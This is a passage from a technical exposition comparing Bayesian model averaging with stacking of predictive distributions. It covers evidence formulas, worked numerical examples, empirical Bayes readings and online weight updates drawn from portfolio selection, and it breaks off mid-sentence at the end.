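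A model's weight also does not measure how much the model contributes. In Geweke and Amisano's pool for stock returns, three models had positive weight. The one with the best individual record had the largest weight, and removing it lowered the total log score by 15.5. Removing the one with the smallest weight, a Markov mixture model that switches between several hidden market states, lowered it by 31.3, because the other two could not easily replace its forecasts.

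### An iterative way to compute the weights

The same ratios provide an algorithm. Start with positive weights and repeatedly multiply each one by its model's average density relative to the pool:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{w_k\, p_k(y_t)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(y_t)}.$$

This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) update for the weights of a mixture. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, derive it for pooling large numbers of professional forecasters and show that it never lowers the score. Call the fraction inside the sum $r_{tk}$, model $k$'s share of the pool's density at outcome $t$. For any new weights $v$, the concavity of the logarithm implies

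$$\log \sum_k v_k\, p_k(y_t) \;\ge\; \sum_k r_{tk} \log \frac{v_k\, p_k(y_t)}{r_{tk}},$$

with equality when $v$ equals the old weights. Summed over time, the right-hand side is largest when each $v_k$ is the average of $r_{tk}$, which is the EM update. The update therefore raises a lower bound that touched the score at the old weights, so the score cannot fall.

BMA computes the same share $r_{tk}$ when it updates on a single outcome, but it then uses that share as the weight for the next outcome. EM computes the shares for all outcomes from the same weights and then averages them, so a long record does not by itself drive the weights to zero or one.

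Convergence can be slow. In the five-day rain example, if A starts with a weight of 0.80, successive updates give 0.76, 0.73 and 0.69 on the way to 0.50. But each update needs only the stored densities, so it takes little computation even with many models.

### The limit with unlimited data

Suppose the outcomes come from a stable process with density $p^*$. For fixed weights, the average log score of the pool $q$ converges to its expected value, which is lower than the expected score of $p^*$ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence $D(p^* \,\|\, q)$. With enough data, stacking therefore finds the pool with the smallest divergence from $p^*$. Le and Clarke prove the corresponding convergence for leave-one-out scores.

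If one of the models is true (the M-closed case), the closest pool is that model alone. When $q = p^*$, the expected value of $p_k(y)/p^*(y)$ is the integral of $p_k(y)$ over the region where $p^*(y) > 0$, which is at most one. The optimality condition therefore holds, and no other model can improve the pool. In this case, stacking and BMA normally agree in the limit.

### Why a worse model earns weight

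When no model is true, the rules can end up far apart. In the two-density example of Geweke and Amisano, the first model nearly rules out a range of outcomes that sometimes occurs. The second covers that range but assigns probability 0.25 to events whose true probability is below 0.001. The expected log scores over 100 outcomes were:

| Forecast | Expected log score |
|---|---|
| Second model alone | −307.5 |
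| First model alone | −269.1 |
| Best pool, with weight 0.092 on the second model | −230.3 |
| True distribution | −225.3 |

The models' log scores differ by 38.4, so with equal priors BMA gives the second model a weight of about $e^{-38.4}$, or $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The BMA forecast is effectively the first model's forecast. Stacking converges to the best pool, which closes almost nine tenths of the gap between the first model and the truth.

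Adding the second model lowers the log score only slightly when the first forecasts well and raises it a lot when the first fails. With 0.908 of the weight on the first model, the pool can score at most $-\log 0.908 = 0.097$ below it on any outcome, or 9.7 over 100 outcomes. Overall, the pool scores 38.8 higher. If that gain comes from the five or so outcomes in the range to which the first model gives little probability, it averages nearly eight points per outcome, and the average must be somewhat higher to offset small losses elsewhere.

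The optimality condition gives the same answer. When the first model has all the weight, the ratio of the second model's density to the pool's is low for most outcomes but enormous for the few to which the first model gives almost no density. Those few raise the average ratio well above one, so the second model must get some weight. As its weight grows, the pool's density at those outcomes rises and the ratios there shrink, and the average falls to one at a weight of 0.092. Geweke and Amisano describe a model's marginal contribution as greatest when it first enters the pool.

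### Neighbouring and duplicate models

In Yao and colleagues' normal example, the data are centred on 3.4 and the eight candidate models on 1 to 8. In the long run, BMA chooses the model centred on 3, whose log score averages 0.08 per outcome below that of the true distribution. The pool closest to the truth puts about 0.62 of its weight on that model and 0.38 on the one centred on 4, which reduces the shortfall to 0.011. The other six models have average relative densities below one and get no weight. In 500 simulations, stacking scored higher than BMA except at extremely small sample sizes.

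The example also shows why it matters to stack distributions rather than means. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the models centred on 3 and 4 give a combined mean of 3.4, but so do weights of 0.66 and 0.34 on the models centred on 1 and 8. The means of the two pools therefore have about the same squared error, although the second pool has a variance of about 12.

Yao and colleagues then added extra copies of the model centred on 4, keeping the sample at 15 observations. BMA with equal priors gives each copy its own share of prior probability. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, the model's total posterior weight is 18 per cent when it is listed once, 53 per cent when it is listed five times and 69 per cent when it is listed ten times. The forecast moves towards that model only because it is listed more often, and in the simulations BMA's log score fell as copies were added.

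Stacking's forecast hardly changed, because copying a model makes no new combined forecast possible. The identical models' individual weights become arbitrary, since any split of their total weight of 0.38 gives the same forecast.

A Bayesian can fix this by giving similar models smaller prior probabilities, which is called dilution. More data also helps, because the copies affect only the prior odds. Exact copies are rare, but many slight variants of one model have much the same effect.

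### What a linear pool cannot do

Even with the best weights, the pool's expected log score in the normal example is 0.011 below that of the true distribution. The pool is too wide, with a variance of 1.24 instead of 1, because its two members have different centres.

Robert Winkler and three co-authors, in a comment published with the same paper, point out that averaging quantiles would solve this example exactly. Each percentile of the combined forecast is the weighted average of that percentile in the two original forecasts, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 shift the normal curve to 3.4 without widening it. They add that a linear pool of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is typically underconfident, meaning too spread out.

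A more serious limit appears when each model captures a different part of an additive effect. Suppose a large house is worth 50 more than average, a good location adds another 50, and the two features are unrelated. One model uses only the size of each house and the other only its location. For a large house in a good location, both models and every pool of them centre their forecasts on 50 above average, but the house is worth 100 above average. Combined point predictions could reach 100 if both weights were one, but the same weights on two densities would give a total probability of two. Averaging quantiles with weights that sum to one does not help either.

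Yao and colleagues acknowledge that stacking cannot recover the truth in such cases, but argue that some pools of models from a long enough list should come close to it. For the two house models, adding a third model that includes both features is a more direct remedy.

Stacking also takes each model as already fitted. A joint mixture model estimates the parameters and weights together, so each component can fit a different part of the data. In an example from Geweke and Amisano, outcomes are normal with variance 1 and a mean of 1 after a positive outcome or −1 after a negative one. One model restricts the mean to at least 1 and the other to at most −1. Each is fitted to all the data, so its estimated variance is 3. Their best pool has an expected log score of −1.866 per outcome, compared with −1.974 for either model alone. A joint mixture reduces both variances to 1 and scores −1.756. The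 true process, which uses the previous outcome, scores −1.419.

*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) acknowledges that if the data really come from a mixture, fitting the components separately is wrong and stacking cannot correct the error. But in a regression experiment with at most 50 observations, Yao and colleagues found that the mixture model, which fits the components jointly, took about 30 times as long to run as stacking and gave worse forecasts.

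A good log score also does not guarantee good forecasts by other measures. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, commenting on Yao and colleagues, tested stacking on 50 points whose true average was zero everywhere, using polynomials of up to degree 30. The stacked forecast's average still wiggled, though less than BMA's. They explain that a Bayesian model can get a good log score by averaging over many curves that are each poor, even though its central prediction is bad. They kept only the simulated samples with a comfortably low Pareto diagnostic, which may have biased the result, and the problem had largely disappeared by about 80 observations. Still, a forecaster who needs accurate averages should check them separately, or stack with a score that measures their accuracy directly.

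## Two marginal likelihoods: mixing whole sequences or mixing each forecast

BMA and stacking start from the same table of numbers, the predictive density that each model gave to each outcome. They differ in the order of two operations. BMA first multiplies each model's densities over time and then averages the products across models:

$$E_{\text{BMA}}(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}).$$

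Stacking first averages across models at each date and then multiplies the averages over time:

$$E_{\text{stack}}(w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the prior probability $\Pr(M_k)$. The product in the first formula is the evidence of model $k$, written $E_k$ below. The second formula is the stacking evidence.

In an invented example, model A gives the first outcome a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.1, while model B gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Each model's evidence is the product of its probabilities, 0.08 for A and 0.07 for B, so with equal priors the BMA evidence is their average, 0.075. Stacking with equal weights averages the models' forecasts for each outcome, which gives 0.45 and 0.40, so the stacking evidence is their product, 0.18.

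By the chain rule, the BMA evidence is also a product of one-step pools, but Bayes' rule updates the weights after each outcome. Both rules give the first outcome a density of 0.45, so they first differ at the second. Because A predicted the first outcome better, BMA raises A's weight from 0.50 to 0.89. A gives the second outcome a density of only 0.1, so BMA's pooled density is 0.167, compared with 0.40 if the weights had stayed at 0.50.

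For two outcomes and the same weights, a direct calculation from the two formulas gives the difference exactly:

$$E_{\text{BMA}}(w) - E_{\text{stack}}(w) = \operatorname{Cov}_w\big(p_k(y_1),\; p_k(y_2 \mid y_1)\big).$$

The covariance is taken across models, with model $k$ weighted by $w_k$. It is positive when the same model does well on both outcomes and negative when different models do well on different outcomes. For A and B it is −0.105. If A had given both outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and B had given both 0.1, the BMA evidence would have been 0.325 and the stacking evidence 0.203.

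### One model for the series or one for each date

Multiplying out the stacking evidence shows what it adds. With two models and two outcomes, it has four terms:

| Model for first outcome | Model for second outcome | Product of densities | Weight in BMA | Weight in stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.08 | $\pi_A$ | $w_A^2$ |
| A | B | 0.56 | 0 | $w_A w_B$ |
| B | A | 0.01 | 0 | $w_A w_B$ |
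| B | B | 0.07 | $\pi_B$ | $w_B^2$ |

In general, let an assignment $z = (z_1,\dots,z_T)$ name one model for each date, and let $n_k(z)$ be the number of dates it gives to model $k$. Then

$$E_{\text{stack}}(w) = \sum_{z} \Big[\prod_{k} w_k^{\,n_k(z)}\Big] \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_{z_t}(y_t \mid \text{past}),$$

where the sum has $K^T$ terms. The BMA evidence keeps only the $K$ assignments that name the same model throughout, and weights them by $\pi_k$.

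Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, derive this expansion for any set of forecasters. They treat both rules as prior distributions over sequences of models. Under BMA's prior, one model is drawn for the whole series, whereas under stacking's prior a model is drawn independently from $w$ at every date. They also describe Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's fixed-share method, which connects the two rules. It makes a new draw at each date with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keeps the current model. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives BMA, and $\alpha = 1$ gives a pool with constant weights.

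The BMA evidence is an average of the models' own evidences, so it can never exceed the largest of them. Koolen and de Rooij (2013) point out in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* that BMA is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best single model but never does better. The evidence of a pool with constant weights can exceed that of the best model, but they note that such a pool learns nothing from the models' past performance. Because the draws are independent, a good record for A does not make the next draw more likely to be A. Stacking learns only when the forecaster uses the record to choose $w$.

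The expansion also gives a simple lower bound on the stacking evidence. Because all the terms are non-negative, the sum is at least as large as the term that assigns the best model to each date. If $w_k$ is the share of dates on which model $k$ is best, the log of that term is the score of a forecaster who always picks the best model, minus at most $\log K$ per outcome. Stacking must therefore beat the best single model whenever perfect switching would gain more than $\log K$ per outcome over that model.

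*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* proves a similar bound for expected scores. Suppose the best model for every outcome has a log density at least $L$ above the others', and no model is best more than a fraction $\rho$ of the time. Stacking then gains at least about $L(1-\rho) - \log K$ per outcome over the best single model. For A and B, the smaller margin is $\log 7 = 1.95$ and each model is best half the time, so the bound is 0.28. The actual gain is 0.41.

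### A hundred outcomes

Now let A and B continue for 100 outcomes. A's log evidence is $50\log(0.08) = -126.3$ and B's is $50\log(0.07) = -133.0$. The odds in favour of A are $(8/7)^{50}$, or about 794 to 1, so with equal priors BMA puts 0.999 of the weight on A.

For stacking, let $w$ be the weight on A. Each pair of outcomes adds

$$\log\big[(0.1 + 0.7w)(0.7 - 0.6w)\big]$$

to the log evidence. The sum is highest at $w = 43/84$, or 0.512, where the pool gives the two kinds of outcome 0.458 and 0.393.

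| Forecast | Weight on A | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Model B alone | 0 | −133.0 |
| BMA with equal priors | 0.5 at the start, 0.999 at the end | −127.0 |
| Model A alone | 1 | −126.3 |
| Pool with equal weights throughout | 0.5 | −85.74 |
| Pool with the stacking weights | 0.512 | −85.72 |

The log evidence is 41.3 higher for stacking than for BMA, a factor of about $10^{18}$ in the evidence itself. A is slightly better than B overall, and BMA's weights reflect that correctly. But A does badly on half the outcomes, and on each of those the pool's density is almost four times A's.

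Both evidences would not change if the same 100 pairs of densities came in a different order, because neither rule takes account of when each model does well. A forecaster who knew that the better model strictly alternates could use A and B in turn and score −29.0.

There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ assignments in this example. The two constant assignments, the only ones BMA considers, contribute a fraction of about $2 \times 10^{-47}$ of the stacking evidence. Even the best assignment, which strictly alternates A and B, contributes only about three parts in a million. Most of the evidence comes from the many assignments that use the better model on roughly 88 of the 100 dates.

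### Why one evidence peaks at a corner

Suppose the forecaster could see the data and then choose $\pi$ to maximize the BMA evidence. Since $E_{\text{BMA}}(\pi) = \sum_k \pi_k E_k$ is linear in $\pi$, the best choice puts all the weight on the model with the largest $E_k$. If several models tie for the largest $E_k$, any split of the weight among them is equally good.

The log BMA evidence and the log stacking evidence are both concave, but they can peak in different places. The log BMA evidence is the logarithm of one linear function, so it peaks at a corner. The log stacking evidence is a sum of $T$ such logarithms, one for each outcome. These can peak at different corners, so their sum can peak in between. With a single outcome the two formulas are identical, and stacking would also pick one model.

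Waxman and colleagues contrast the two rules by saying that the BMA evidence is a mixture whose components do not depend on $w$. This distinguishes BMA from stacking only if "components" means the whole-sequence evidences, each of which BMA multiplies by a single factor of $\pi_k$. The single predictive densities $p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})$ do not contain the weights under either rule. In the stacking evidence the weights enter at every date, so it is a polynomial of degree $T$ in $w$, whereas the BMA evidence has degree one in $\pi$.

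The degree determines how much a forecaster can learn about the weights from the data. BMA assumes a single draw from $\pi$, however long the series. Suppose a forecaster with two models puts a uniform prior on $\pi_A$ and then learns from the data, with certainty, that A generated every outcome. The posterior density of $\pi_A$ is $2\pi_A$, with a mean of 2/3, and further data will not change it. Stacking assumes $T$ draws from $w$. With a uniform prior on A's weight in the 100-outcome example, the posterior standard deviation is 0.06, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

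### Both rules as empirical Bayes

Waxman and colleagues interpret both rules as empirical Bayes. For stacking, the hyperparameter is $w$ and the evidence is $E_{\text{stack}}(w)$. The stacking weights maximise this evidence, so by definition they are the empirical Bayes estimate.

Their argument for BMA takes more steps. They show that BMA's updates are those of an algorithm that seeks the weights with the highest value of

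$$\sum_{k} w_k \log E_k,$$

the weighted average of the models' own log scores. This average is at most $\max_k \log E_k$, and it reaches that value when the best model has a weight of one. They then use Jensen's inequality, by which an average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\sum_{k} w_k \log E_k \;\le\; \log \sum_{k} w_k E_k = \log E_{\text{BMA}}(w).$$

BMA's implicit objective is thus a lower bound on its log evidence with $w$ as the prior, and both are largest at the same corner, where one model has all the weight. On this reading, BMA is empirical Bayes over an indicator variable that selects a single model for the whole series.

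The same average is also a lower bound on the log stacking evidence. Waxman and colleagues do not say so, but it follows by applying Jensen's inequality at each date and adding up the results:

$$\sum_{k} w_k \log E_k = \sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_k \log p_k(y_t \mid \text{past}) \;\le\; \log E_{\text{stack}}(w).$$

With equal weights in the 100-outcome example, the average is −129.6, BMA gives −127.0 and stacking gives −85.7. At a corner of the simplex, where one model has all the weight, the three quantities are equal. The maximised stacking evidence is therefore never lower than the maximised BMA evidence. At any given weights inside the simplex, either evidence can be larger, as in the two-outcome examples.

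This account fits Minka's description of BMA as soft model selection. But the parallel between the two rules is not exact, and some of the differences affect how a forecaster should use it.

### BMA does not maximise

In BMA, the forecaster fixes $\pi$ in advance instead of fitting it to the data. After 10 outcomes of the example, BMA with equal priors gives A a weight of 0.66, while maximising over $\pi$ would give A all the weight. The two methods agree only in the limit, as the ratio of one model's evidence to that of each other model grows without bound.

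Treating $\pi$ as unknown and averaging over it doesn't help BMA either. The evidence is linear in $\pi$, so averaging over any distribution for $\pi$ gives the same result as using its mean. A forecaster who puts a uniform distribution on the prior probabilities ends up with ordinary equal-prior BMA. Averaging over $w$ in the stacking evidence does change the forecaster's behaviour, as the last part of this section shows.

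### Leave-one-out densities do not form an evidence

The stacking evidence is a joint probability only in its sequential form. Each factor is then a proper distribution for the next outcome given the past, so for any fixed $w$ the products sum to one over all possible series, whereas products of leave-one-out densities need not.

For the earlier record of wet, wet, dry, the evidence for the rain model with a uniform prior was 1/12. The leave-one-out probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, and their product is 1/16. Such products cannot be probabilities of the records, because they sum to 1.22 over all eight possible three-day records.

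Statisticians use such products anyway. Yao and colleagues trace them to a 1979 proposal by Seymour Geisser and William Eddy, who substituted them for marginal likelihoods when comparing models. Weights in proportion to these products give a method that Yao and colleagues call pseudo-BMA. Which densities to use and when to mix them are therefore separate choices:

| | One-step densities | Leave-one-out densities |
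|---|---|---|
| Multiply first, then mix | BMA | Pseudo-BMA |
| Mix first, then multiply | Sequential stacking | Leave-one-out stacking |

Pseudo-BMA is less sensitive to vague priors than BMA, but its weights also depend exponentially on differences in total score, so they concentrate in the same way. Mixing at each outcome, rather than cross-validation by itself, keeps several models in the forecast.

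*Bayesian hierarchical stacking* explains why the leave-one-out objective can still be treated as a likelihood for $w$. If the forecaster fitted the models to a second data set of the same size, the pool's density at each original outcome would be a valid likelihood, because those outcomes had no part in the fitting. Without a second data set, a model's leave-one-out density estimates what its density would be on average over such data sets. The resulting likelihood is approximate, but good enough to combine with a prior on the weights.

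A drawback of the sequential form is that its value depends on the order of the data, even when the data have no natural order. Suppose one model fixes the chance of rain at 0.5 and the other puts a uniform prior on it. With equal weights, the stacking evidence for two wet days and one dry day is 0.109 if the dry day comes last and 0.104 if it comes first. The BMA evidence is 0.104 in any order. Each model's own marginal likelihood is also the same in any order, but the order changes which predictive probabilities the pool averages together. A forecaster with unordered data can average the log evidence over several random orders, though this takes more computation.

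### The stacking evidence is not that of an ordinary mixture

The expansion can be read literally as a process that draws a model at each date and generates the outcome from it. An ordinary mixture model assumes the same process, but its marginal likelihood is different if the components have unknown parameters. Each component's parameters are then estimated only from the outcomes assigned to it, whereas in stacking each model's parameters are estimated from all past outcomes, including those assigned to other models.

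The two marginal likelihoods already differ after two wet days. Model F fixes the chance of rain at 0.5, and model U puts a uniform prior on it. Suppose the first day is assigned to F and the second to U. An ordinary mixture updates U only on days assigned to it, so U still gives rain a probability of 1/2 on the second day, and the product of the two days' probabilities is 1/4. Stacking also updates U on the first day, so U gives 2/3 and the product is 1/3. The other three assignments have the same products under both methods. With equal weights, the evidence is 0.271 for the mixture and 0.292 for stacking.

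Stacking can give a lower marginal likelihood as well as a higher one. It was lower in Geweke and Amisano's example of the two fitted regimes, where learning from all the data made the components less distinct.

When the components have no unknown parameters, there is nothing to learn, so the two evidences are identical. This is true of the eight normal distributions, whose means and variances are fixed. Yao and colleagues note that stacking them is almost the same as fitting a mixture model, apart from the lack of a prior. The two evidences are also identical for A and B, because the example gives their densities.

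The stacking evidence corresponds to a possible but odd data-generating process. At each date, the process would draw a model from $w$, and that model would produce the outcome from its current forecast, which conditions on all earlier outcomes as if the model had generated them itself. Hardly anyone would propose this as a description of inflation or the weather. Koolen and de Rooij argue more generally that priors over sequences of models are hard to interpret as beliefs about a true sequence, because the models only predict the data and do not generate them. It is safer to treat $w$ as a hyperparameter of a forecasting system and judge it by the resulting forecasts.

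### What the weights estimate

This also affects what individual weights mean. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024), in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, describe a BMA weight as the posterior probability that the model generated the data, and a stacking weight as an estimate of the probability that a new data point comes from that model. Their description of stacking fits if outcomes come from a mixture of the models' forecasts, but in the alternating example they do not. A is reliably good on odd dates and bad on even ones, so its weight of 0.512 cannot be the probability that A generates the next outcome.

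Stacking weights still have a looser interpretation. According to Yao, Pirš and colleagues, in the appendices to *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, BMA computes roughly the probability that a model is true, and stacking computes roughly the probability that it is the best. Model A, for example, is better on half the dates, and its stacking weight is close to a half. The approximation is good when the models' densities differ widely at most outcomes, and poor when the models are similar.

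In their illustration, outcomes are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The first model spreads 99 per cent of its probability evenly between −4 and 0 and the other 1 per cent evenly between 0 and 2. The second puts 1 per cent in the lower range and 99 per cent in the upper. The first model gives the higher density to three quarters of the outcomes, and its stacking weight is 0.755.

Raising the smaller share from 1 to 20 per cent in both models makes them more alike. A calculation from the same densities shows that the two rules respond in opposite directions. The first model's average lead in log score falls from 2.3 to 0.7 per outcome, so BMA moves towards it more slowly. Its stacking weight rises to 0.917, because it now covers the outcomes above 0 fairly well by itself and adding the second model improves the forecast less.

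### Comparing a maximum with an average

The comparison behind the lead of 41.3 in the 100-outcome example is not quite fair, because the BMA evidence uses prior probabilities chosen in advance, while the stacking evidence uses the weights that fit best after the outcomes were known. A maximum over $w$ is always at least as high as an average over $w$, and with many models the difference can be large even if the extra flexibility does not improve the forecasts.

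To compare stacking with BMA on equal terms, we can put a prior on $w$ and average the stacking evidence over it. With a uniform prior on A's weight, the log stacking evidence falls by 1.8, from −85.7 to −87.5, which is still 39.4 higher than BMA's. Equal weights chosen in advance would have done nearly as well as the stacking weights, so choosing the weights after seeing the data explains almost none of the difference.

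In other cases the penalty reverses the verdict. Suppose A gives every one of 100 outcomes 0.8 and B gives every one 0.1. Stacking puts all its weight on A:

| Log evidence | A and B take turns | A always better |
|---|---|---|
| BMA, equal priors | −127.0 | −23.0 |
| Stacking, maximised over $w$ | −85.7 | −22.3 |
| Stacking, averaged over $w$ | −87.5 | −26.8 |

When A is always better, stacking's maximised evidence is 0.7 above BMA's, but its averaged evidence is 3.8 below BMA's. BMA describes these data better, although a comparison without a penalty would favour stacking.

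Koolen and de Rooij show that under a standard prior, the Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to one half, the penalty for averaging is at most about $\tfrac{K-1}{2}\log T$ plus a constant, whatever the data. When the best pool beats the best single model by a fixed amount per outcome, its lead grows in proportion to $T$ and eventually exceeds the penalty. If no pool beats the best single model, the penalty remains, while BMA with equal priors never falls more than $\log K$ behind that model. With short series and many models, the penalty can exceed any real gain from pooling.

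### Averaging over the weights instead of maximising

Averaging over $w$ is useful for forecasting as well as for comparing evidences. It implements Minka's proposal to apply BMA to "stacked" models, which are linear combinations of the hypotheses. Each value of $w$ is treated as a separate model with evidence $E_{\text{stack}}(w)$ and prior density $p(w)$.

Bayes' rule gives the weights a posterior density proportional to $p(w)\,E_{\text{stack}}(w)$. The forecast for the next outcome averages the pool over this posterior. Because the pool is linear in $w$, this average is a single pool whose weights are the posterior means. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* uses this fact to avoid using thousands of simulated weights in every forecast. Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, a method for dividing money among stocks, uses the same average.

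The posterior still concentrates as the data accumulate, as BMA's does, but now on a set of weights. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of A's weight after 100 alternating outcomes is 0.51, practically the same as the stacking weight. BMA, which applies the same rule of probability to the candidate models themselves, put 0.999 on A.

The expansion into assignments shows how the average protects a forecaster when one model is best throughout. With fixed equal weights, the assignment of A to all 100 dates has a prior probability of $2^{-100}$. With a uniform prior on $w$, it has probability $\int_0^1 w^{100}\,dw = 1/101$. Constant assignments become far more probable because the draws are no longer independent. A run of A's suggests that $w$ is high, so the forecaster learns from the record. That is why the average scored only 4.5 below A when A was always better, whereas a pool with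 fixed equal weights would have scored 57.5 below A.

Exact averaging is practical only when there are few models. An assignment's weight depends only on how many dates each model has, so the computer can group the $K^T$ terms by those counts. With 100 outcomes, there are 101 groups for two models and about four trillion for ten. Koolen and de Rooij describe the exact calculation as feasible for two models and unmanageable for many. When the exact calculation is unmanageable, the forecaster has to approximate the average with simulated weights or a grid.

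Monteith and colleagues used both kinds of approximation in the experiments that found a gain over ordinary BMA. Their first version gave each of ten decision trees a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which produces $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. They rescaled the weights in each combination to sum to one and gave every combination equal prior probability. The second version drew the same number of combinations at random, three at a time, and after each batch shifted the sampling distribution towards the most probable of the three. Across the 50 data sets, the first version was significantly more accurate than two of its four rival methods, and the second was significantly more accurate than three.

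These experiments support Minka's idea but do not test the averaged stacking evidence itself. Monteith and colleagues scored each combination by whether its vote was right, not by the probability it gave to the correct class. Their grid also limits each tree's weight to between 1/28 and 3/12, so the method could not have chosen a single tree even if one had been best. Part of its advantage over BMA may come from that restriction, which keeps every combination fairly close to an equal vote.

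## Updating the weights as each outcome arrives

Stacking as described so far chooses the weights that best fit a complete record. A forecaster who issues a forecast every day has to choose weights before each outcome and can revise them only afterwards. On day $t$, the forecaster pools the models' predictive distributions with weights $w_t$, observes $y_t$, and scores the log of the pool's density at $y_t$. The forecaster then uses the density each model gave to $y_t$ to choose $w_{t+1}$. Online stacking aims to score nearly as well as the best pool with fixed weights, which the forecaster can identify only after the last outcome.

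Stacking weights can be updated by recomputing them from the whole record after each outcome, but the weights are erratic at first. Consider the two models from the previous section that alternate in quality. On odd dates, A gives the outcome a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.1. On even dates, A gives it 0.1 and B gives it 0.7. After one outcome, the best weights put all the weight on A, so the combined forecast gives the second outcome a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.40 under equal weights. If A had given the second outcome a probability of zero, the log score would have been minus infinity.

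Regret is the total log score of a benchmark chosen with hindsight minus the forecaster's own. The benchmark can be the best single model or the best fixed pool. The pool is harder to match, because a single model is just a pool with all its weight on that model. The bounds below hold for every possible sequence of densities, even one an adversary picks to make the forecaster do badly, so they need no assumption about whether any model is true.

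### Forecasting as portfolio selection

Most of these bounds come from a finance problem that Thomas Cover posed in 1991. Each morning, an investor divides their money among $K$ assets, putting a fraction $w_{t,k}$ in asset $k$. If asset $k$'s closing price is $r_{t,k}$ times its opening price, the investor's wealth is multiplied by $\sum_k w_{t,k}\, r_{t,k}$ that day. Replacing each price ratio with the predictive density $p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})$ turns the daily growth factor into the pool's density at the outcome, and log wealth into the total log score. Waxman and colleagues point out that online stacking is therefore the same problem, so the portfolio algorithms and proofs apply unchanged.

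Fixed stacking weights correspond to a constantly rebalanced portfolio, in which the investor trades every day to restore the same fractions. If the investor starts with \$1, the final wealth equals the stacking evidence. BMA corresponds to splitting the \$1 once, in proportions $\pi_k$, and never trading again. The final wealth is then $\sum_k \pi_k \prod_t r_{t,k}$, which is the BMA evidence. The assets that have risen most come to dominate this second portfolio, just as the best-scoring model comes to dominate BMA's weights.

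*Online Portfolio Selection* (Li and Hoi, 2012) repeats a classic example with cash and one volatile stock, which doubles on odd days and halves on even days. Neither asset gains over two days, but an investor who restores a half-and-half split every morning multiplies their wealth by 3/2 and then by 3/4, a gain of 12.5 per cent every two days. The same arithmetic applies to forecasts. Suppose one model gives each day's actual outcome a probability of 0.4, while another alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities over two days gives 0.16 for each model and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for a pool that weights them equally.

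The portfolio model assumes that trading is free, that the investor can buy or sell any quantity at the closing price, and that the trades do not move prices. Li and Hoi call transaction costs an unavoidable issue in reality. These assumptions are harmless in forecasting, because changing the weights incurs no fee and does not affect the models' densities. Multiplying every model's density at one date by the same factor also leaves the regret unchanged, because it changes the forecaster's score and the benchmark's by the same amount.

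### Three ways to revise the weights

Here $q_t$ is the pool's density at $y_t$, and $p_k(y_t)$ is short for $p_k(y_t \mid \text{past})$. The three updates in this section use the ratio $p_k(y_t)/q_t$, which is the derivative of the log score with respect to $w_k$. At the best fixed weights, this ratio averages one for every model with positive weight. The updates move weight towards models whose ratio is currently high.

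Exponentiated gradient, which David Helmbold and colleagues applied to portfolios in 1998, multiplies each weight by an exponential of the ratio and rescales:

$$w_{t+1,k} = \frac{w_{t,k}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, p_k(y_t)/q_t\big)}{\sum_j w_{t,j}\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, p_j(y_t)/q_t\big)}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ controls how far the weights move.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, use a linear factor instead:

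$$w_{t+1,k} = w_{t,k}\Big(1 - \eta + \eta\, \frac{p_k(y_t)}{q_t}\Big) = (1-\eta)\, w_{t,k} + \eta\, \frac{w_{t,k}\, p_k(y_t)}{q_t}.$$

The last fraction is the weight that BMA would give the model after this outcome. Soft-Bayes therefore moves each weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its BMA value, and setting $\eta = 1$ gives the BMA update. The new weights already sum to one, so they need no rescaling.

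Suppose the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and the two models assign the outcome densities of 0.8 and 0.1. The pool's density is 0.45, and the ratios of the models' densities to it are 1.78 and 0.22. BMA raises the first model's weight to 0.889. At a learning rate of 0.1, exponentiated gradient and Soft-Bayes both raise it to about 0.539. If the models then assign the next outcome densities of 0.1 and 0.7, the pool's density for that outcome is 0.167 with the BMA weights and 0.377 with the weights from either of the other two methods.

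The two slow updates part company when a model with little weight is suddenly right. Suppose the first model has a weight of 0.01 and the densities are 0.8 and 0.001:

| First model's weight and the two densities | BMA | Exponentiated gradient, rate 0.1 | Soft-Bayes, rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 0.5, densities 0.8 and 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.539 | 0.539 |
| Weight 0.01, densities 0.8 and 0.001 | 0.890 | 0.987 | 0.098 |

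The ratio for the first model is now 89, and exponentiating even a tenth of that moves the model's weight past the value BMA would give it. Soft-Bayes raises a weight by at most $\eta$ in one step, and a model keeps at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of its weight even if it gave the outcome a density of zero.

The online Newton step also keeps track of how much the past outcomes have revealed about each direction in which the weights could move. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*, set out the standard version. For the log score, it works as follows:

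1. Collect the ratios $p_k(y_t)/q_t$ in a vector $g_t$.
2. Add $g_t g_t^\top$ to a running matrix, so that $A_t = A_{t-1} + g_t g_t^\top$, starting from a small multiple $\epsilon$ of the identity matrix.
3. Move the weights to $w_t + \tfrac{1}{\gamma} A_t^{-1} g_t$, where $\gamma$ is a constant that depends on how large the ratios can get.
4. Replace the result with the nearest valid weights, measuring distance with $A_t$.

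With two models there is only one free weight, and the four steps reduce to

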